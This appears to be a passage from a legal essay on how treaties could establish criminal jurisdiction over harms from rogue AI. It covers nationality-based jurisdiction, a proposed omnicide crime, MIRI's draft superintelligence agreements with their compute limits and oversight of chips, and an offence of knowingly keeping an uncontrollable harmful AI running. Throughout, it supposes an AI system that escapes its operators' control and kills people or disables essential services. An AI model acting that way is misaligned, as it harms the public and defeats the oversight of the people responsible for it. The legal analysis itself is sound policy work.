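Scher-Zagier mainly criticises the clause that lets a state try anyone who commits an offence against one of its nationals. He imagines an American journalist, working in the United States, who finds an unprotected company database and reports that it exposes Russians' personal data. Russia could call this illegal access, since the convention lets each state decide whether that offence requires dishonest intent. If the journalist later passed through Istanbul, Russia could ask Turkey to arrest and extradite her.

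In a similar case in 1886, Mexico arrested A. K. Cutting, an American editor, for publishing an attack on a Mexican rival in a Texas newspaper. A court sentenced him to a year's hard labour under a statute covering crimes against Mexicans anywhere in the world. The US secretary of state, Thomas Bayard, protested that every American editor who entered Mexico would run the same risk. John Bassett Moore wrote a report on the case and, forty years later, dissented in the *Lotus* case over a similar Turkish law.

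Scher-Zagier argues that such prosecutions override another country's decision to leave some conduct unpunished, for example to protect free speech. They are also unfair, because nobody can know the criminal law of every country whose citizens they might affect. A government can also write its offences to target foreign critics. France is unusual in claiming jurisdiction on this ground over almost any crime, and its justice minister called the rule "manifest imperialism" in 1989.

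Negotiators gave the clause little attention. They copied it word for word from UN treaties on organised crime and corruption, which cover narrower offences, and discussed it in closed meetings. Scher-Zagier would prefer to remove the clause, or at least limit it to violent offences that all states condemn.

Removing the clause would help the journalist less than he suggests, because Russia could still argue that the harm took effect on its territory. Turkey could refuse to extradite her if the offence is political or is not a crime in Turkey, but the convention does not require it to refuse. Narrowing the definition of the offence would protect her better than reducing the number of states that can try it.

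His argument also applies to AI. If a rogue AI harmed people from 150 countries, a treaty based on the victims' nationality would let all 150 claim jurisdiction over the engineer. This would be close to universal jurisdiction, but the crime would not have to be grave.

### Omnicide

A more ambitious proposal would make omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, an international crime with its own convention. Its advocates argue, with some justification, that omnicide differs from genocide and crimes against humanity in more than scale. Someone who acted alone and released a system to kill everyone might be guilty of neither, because he would not be targeting a protected group or following an organisation's policy. No court could try the completed crime, so in practice the convention would have to punish attempts and preparation.

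An offence that required intent to kill would apply to very few people. It would cover Bengio's imagined builder, who creates a rogue AI out of hatred, but not an engineer who cuts corners without meaning to kill anyone. A lesser offence, comparable to manslaughter, could cover people who knowingly take a high risk of destroying humanity. That might apply to the managers of AI companies, but a court would have to decide how high the risk was. Nuclear-armed states would also worry that a prosecutor might apply the offence to a plan for nuclear war.

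The evidence about the risk of an AI catastrophe could not easily support a criminal conviction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability, but argue that states must regulate AI because the right to life and the precautionary principle require action against grave threats even when the science is uncertain. This reasoning suits a duty on governments, but not a criminal trial, where the court has to resolve uncertainty in favour of the accused.

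### The draft agreements against superintelligence

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produced two draft agreements to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. MIRI is an American organisation that expects such a system to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revises that draft and would put the United States and China in charge, each with a veto, instead of a council of fifteen states.

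Both drafts define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the drafts prohibit earlier steps. They ban training any system with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and require international oversight of training runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together would cost about $500,000, would have to be in a monitored facility. The drafts also restrict research that would make AI more capable or easier to train.

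These rules would bind governments. A state that joined could not fund, host or teach banned research, or supply chips for it. It would also have to stop people within its jurisdiction from carrying out such research. Each state would set its own penalties. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part of the work under its authority.

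Neither draft includes a clause that would let a state try a foreigner who has no link to it. Both mention international crimes only in a footnote. It suggests that states might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". Few researchers would fit that description, since those who want to build such systems generally say that humanity will benefit.

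The drafts rely instead on action between states. MIRI's text would permit "Protective Actions" as a last resort against any country where someone is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country has joined. These include sabotage by hacking and military strikes on AI hardware. A government could therefore bomb a foreign data centre, but the treaty would give it no power to try the centre's director if he later entered its territory. An extradite-or-prosecute clause would be a much milder measure, and its absence looks like an oversight. MIRI acknowledges that the writers are not experts in international law.

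Some of the drafts' rules would also have to change before a court could use them to convict anyone. Both drafts treat unauthorised development that breaks the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. That may be reasonable when governments are deciding whether to inspect a laboratory, but in a criminal trial it would mean the prosecution did not have to prove intent. An official could also lower the training limit for thirty days with immediate effect, so a researcher might break the law without knowing it had changed.

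The drafts would do little about a rogue AI that already exists. Scher and colleagues explain that their framework focuses on training because controls on running existing systems would be more invasive. The New Zealand volunteer, who trains nothing, would probably break none of the rules if he restarted copies of such an AI on a few small machines.

### The planned convention on crimes against humanity

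Governments are much closer to a treaty on crimes against humanity. The International Law Commission finished a draft in 2019, and in December 2024 the General Assembly decided to hold a conference to negotiate the treaty. Preparatory meetings are scheduled for 2026 and 2027, and the conference for 2028 and 2029.

Article 7 of the Commission's draft requires each party to establish jurisdiction over crimes on its territory and crimes by its nationals. It may also do so when the victim is a national. It must establish jurisdiction over any suspect who is on its territory and whom it does not extradite or surrender to an international court, and Article 10 requires it to submit the case to its prosecutors. The torture convention follows the same model. The draft would give Portugal a duty to act where it may now have only a disputed power to do so.

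The draft also requires states to punish aiding and assisting, but it omits the Rome Statute's requirement that the helper act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. States could therefore require only knowledge, which would make it easier to convict the managers of the Singapore exchange.

But the convention would not add a new crime. The Commission copied most of the Rome Statute's definition, including the policy requirement, which a rogue AI's attack would probably not meet. Governments could add an AI offence during the negotiations, but that would reopen a definition the Commission kept largely because so many states had already accepted it.

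### What a drafter would have to decide

A separate treaty modeled on those against hijacking would be a more practical way to reach the volunteer and the exchange. Its drafters would first have to choose which act to forbid. Large training runs are easy to measure, but they harm nobody by themselves, and few governments would let a foreign court imprison their citizens for conducting one. A ban on releasing dangerous systems would be more closely tied to the harm, but prosecutors would have to prove how dangerous a system was before it had done anything.

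The narrowest option is to punish people who keep a harmful AI system running. The treaty could make it a crime to run, host, pay for or restart a system while knowing that it is killing people or disabling essential services and that nobody responsible for it can control it. A prosecutor could then point to actual damage. The prosecutor also would not have to prove that the defendant helped a human perpetrator, as accomplice liability requires, because keeping the system running would itself be the crime. A second offence could cover anyone who deliberately releases a system to cause such harm.

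For people who keep a system running, the natural mental element is knowledge. The treaty should treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as knowing it, which would cover a server owner who leaves a warning unopened. The treaty could also cover an engineer who recklessly releases a system, but other governments would be less willing to let any state try her for that. Strict liability is better left to national law. The server owner would also need a short period to check a warning and move other customers' data before it became a crime not to disconnect the machines.

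The treaty could let prosecutors collect evidence while a suspect is abroad but require him to be present for trial. Evidence about a rogue AI may disappear quickly as machines fail or companies delete their logs, so waiting to collect it until the suspect enters the country could ruin a case. The state should have to offer the case to countries with closer links, such as Canada and Kenya, before trying him, and go ahead only if none of them is able and genuinely willing to prosecute.

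A treaty on rogue AI would need a separate clause on immunity. Pinochet lost his immunity for torture because that crime always involves officials, and that reasoning would not apply to an AI offence that private people can also commit. Without an express exception, a former minister who had ordered officials to keep a rogue AI running could claim immunity for an official act. Serving leaders would almost certainly keep their immunity, since governments would not sign a treaty that removed it.

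The clause protecting research would be the hardest to write, because a scientist who restarts a captured copy of the system to study it does much the same thing as the volunteer. The Budapest Convention protects people who possess hacking tools for authorised testing, and an AI treaty could do the same for people who study rogue systems. But an exemption for anyone who acts in good faith would be too wide, because the volunteer might sincerely believe he is preserving something valuable. It would be safer to require the scientist to isolate the copy and notify a public authority beforehand. Even without an exemption, the proposed offence would not cover a company that let a system escape during a test, unless the company learned of the harm and kept the system running.

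### Objections and replies

Critics could say that any such offence would be too vague because control is a matter of degree. An operator may be able to stop some copies of a system but not others. Governments could not agree on a definition of terrorism, so they wrote treaties on particular acts, and an AI treaty could likewise list the harms it covers, such as deaths or the failure of hospitals and power grids. Doubts about control would remain, but a court could ask whether anyone was able to stop the harm when the accused acted. A precise definition might become outdated as the technology changes, so the treaty would need a procedure for amendments, and these should apply only to later conduct.

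Political prosecutions are a more serious danger. Scher-Zagier describes how Pakistan arrested two journalists in 2021 on suspicion of electronic forgery and transmitting malicious code, apparently because of their political commentary. A government could just as easily accuse a foreign critic of helping a rogue AI. The treaty could require states to refuse extradition when the conduct is not a crime in both countries or the request is a pretext for persecution. It could also exclude cases without deaths or serious physical damage, so that it would not cover most speech. These safeguards depend on an honest court in the country that holds the suspect, so they would not help a critic who travels to the country accusing her, though such a government could also invent an ordinary criminal charge.

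The states with the leading laboratories might refuse to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their agreement, and they consider the United States and China essential to it. A treaty without them could still apply to American and Chinese citizens abroad, but only if its members were prepared to resist the kind of pressure that made Belgium and Spain narrow their universal jurisdiction laws. The narrower offence has better prospects, because it would not restrict what a laboratory may build. It would also be useful even if neither country joined, since a rogue AI may depend on server firms, exchanges and volunteers in many other countries.

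Parker bases his case for universal jurisdiction on deterrence, which he says requires quick and certain prosecution, but prosecution under universal jurisdiction has been neither quick nor certain. The threat of arrest abroad will not deter software or a person who wants to destroy humanity. It should work better on companies that have property, lawyers and staff who travel. An exchange's managers would have good reason to freeze a suspicious account if they otherwise risked prison in any member state. AI developers may also be easier to deter than most criminals. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, and expect most researchers to want to obey the law and keep their jobs.
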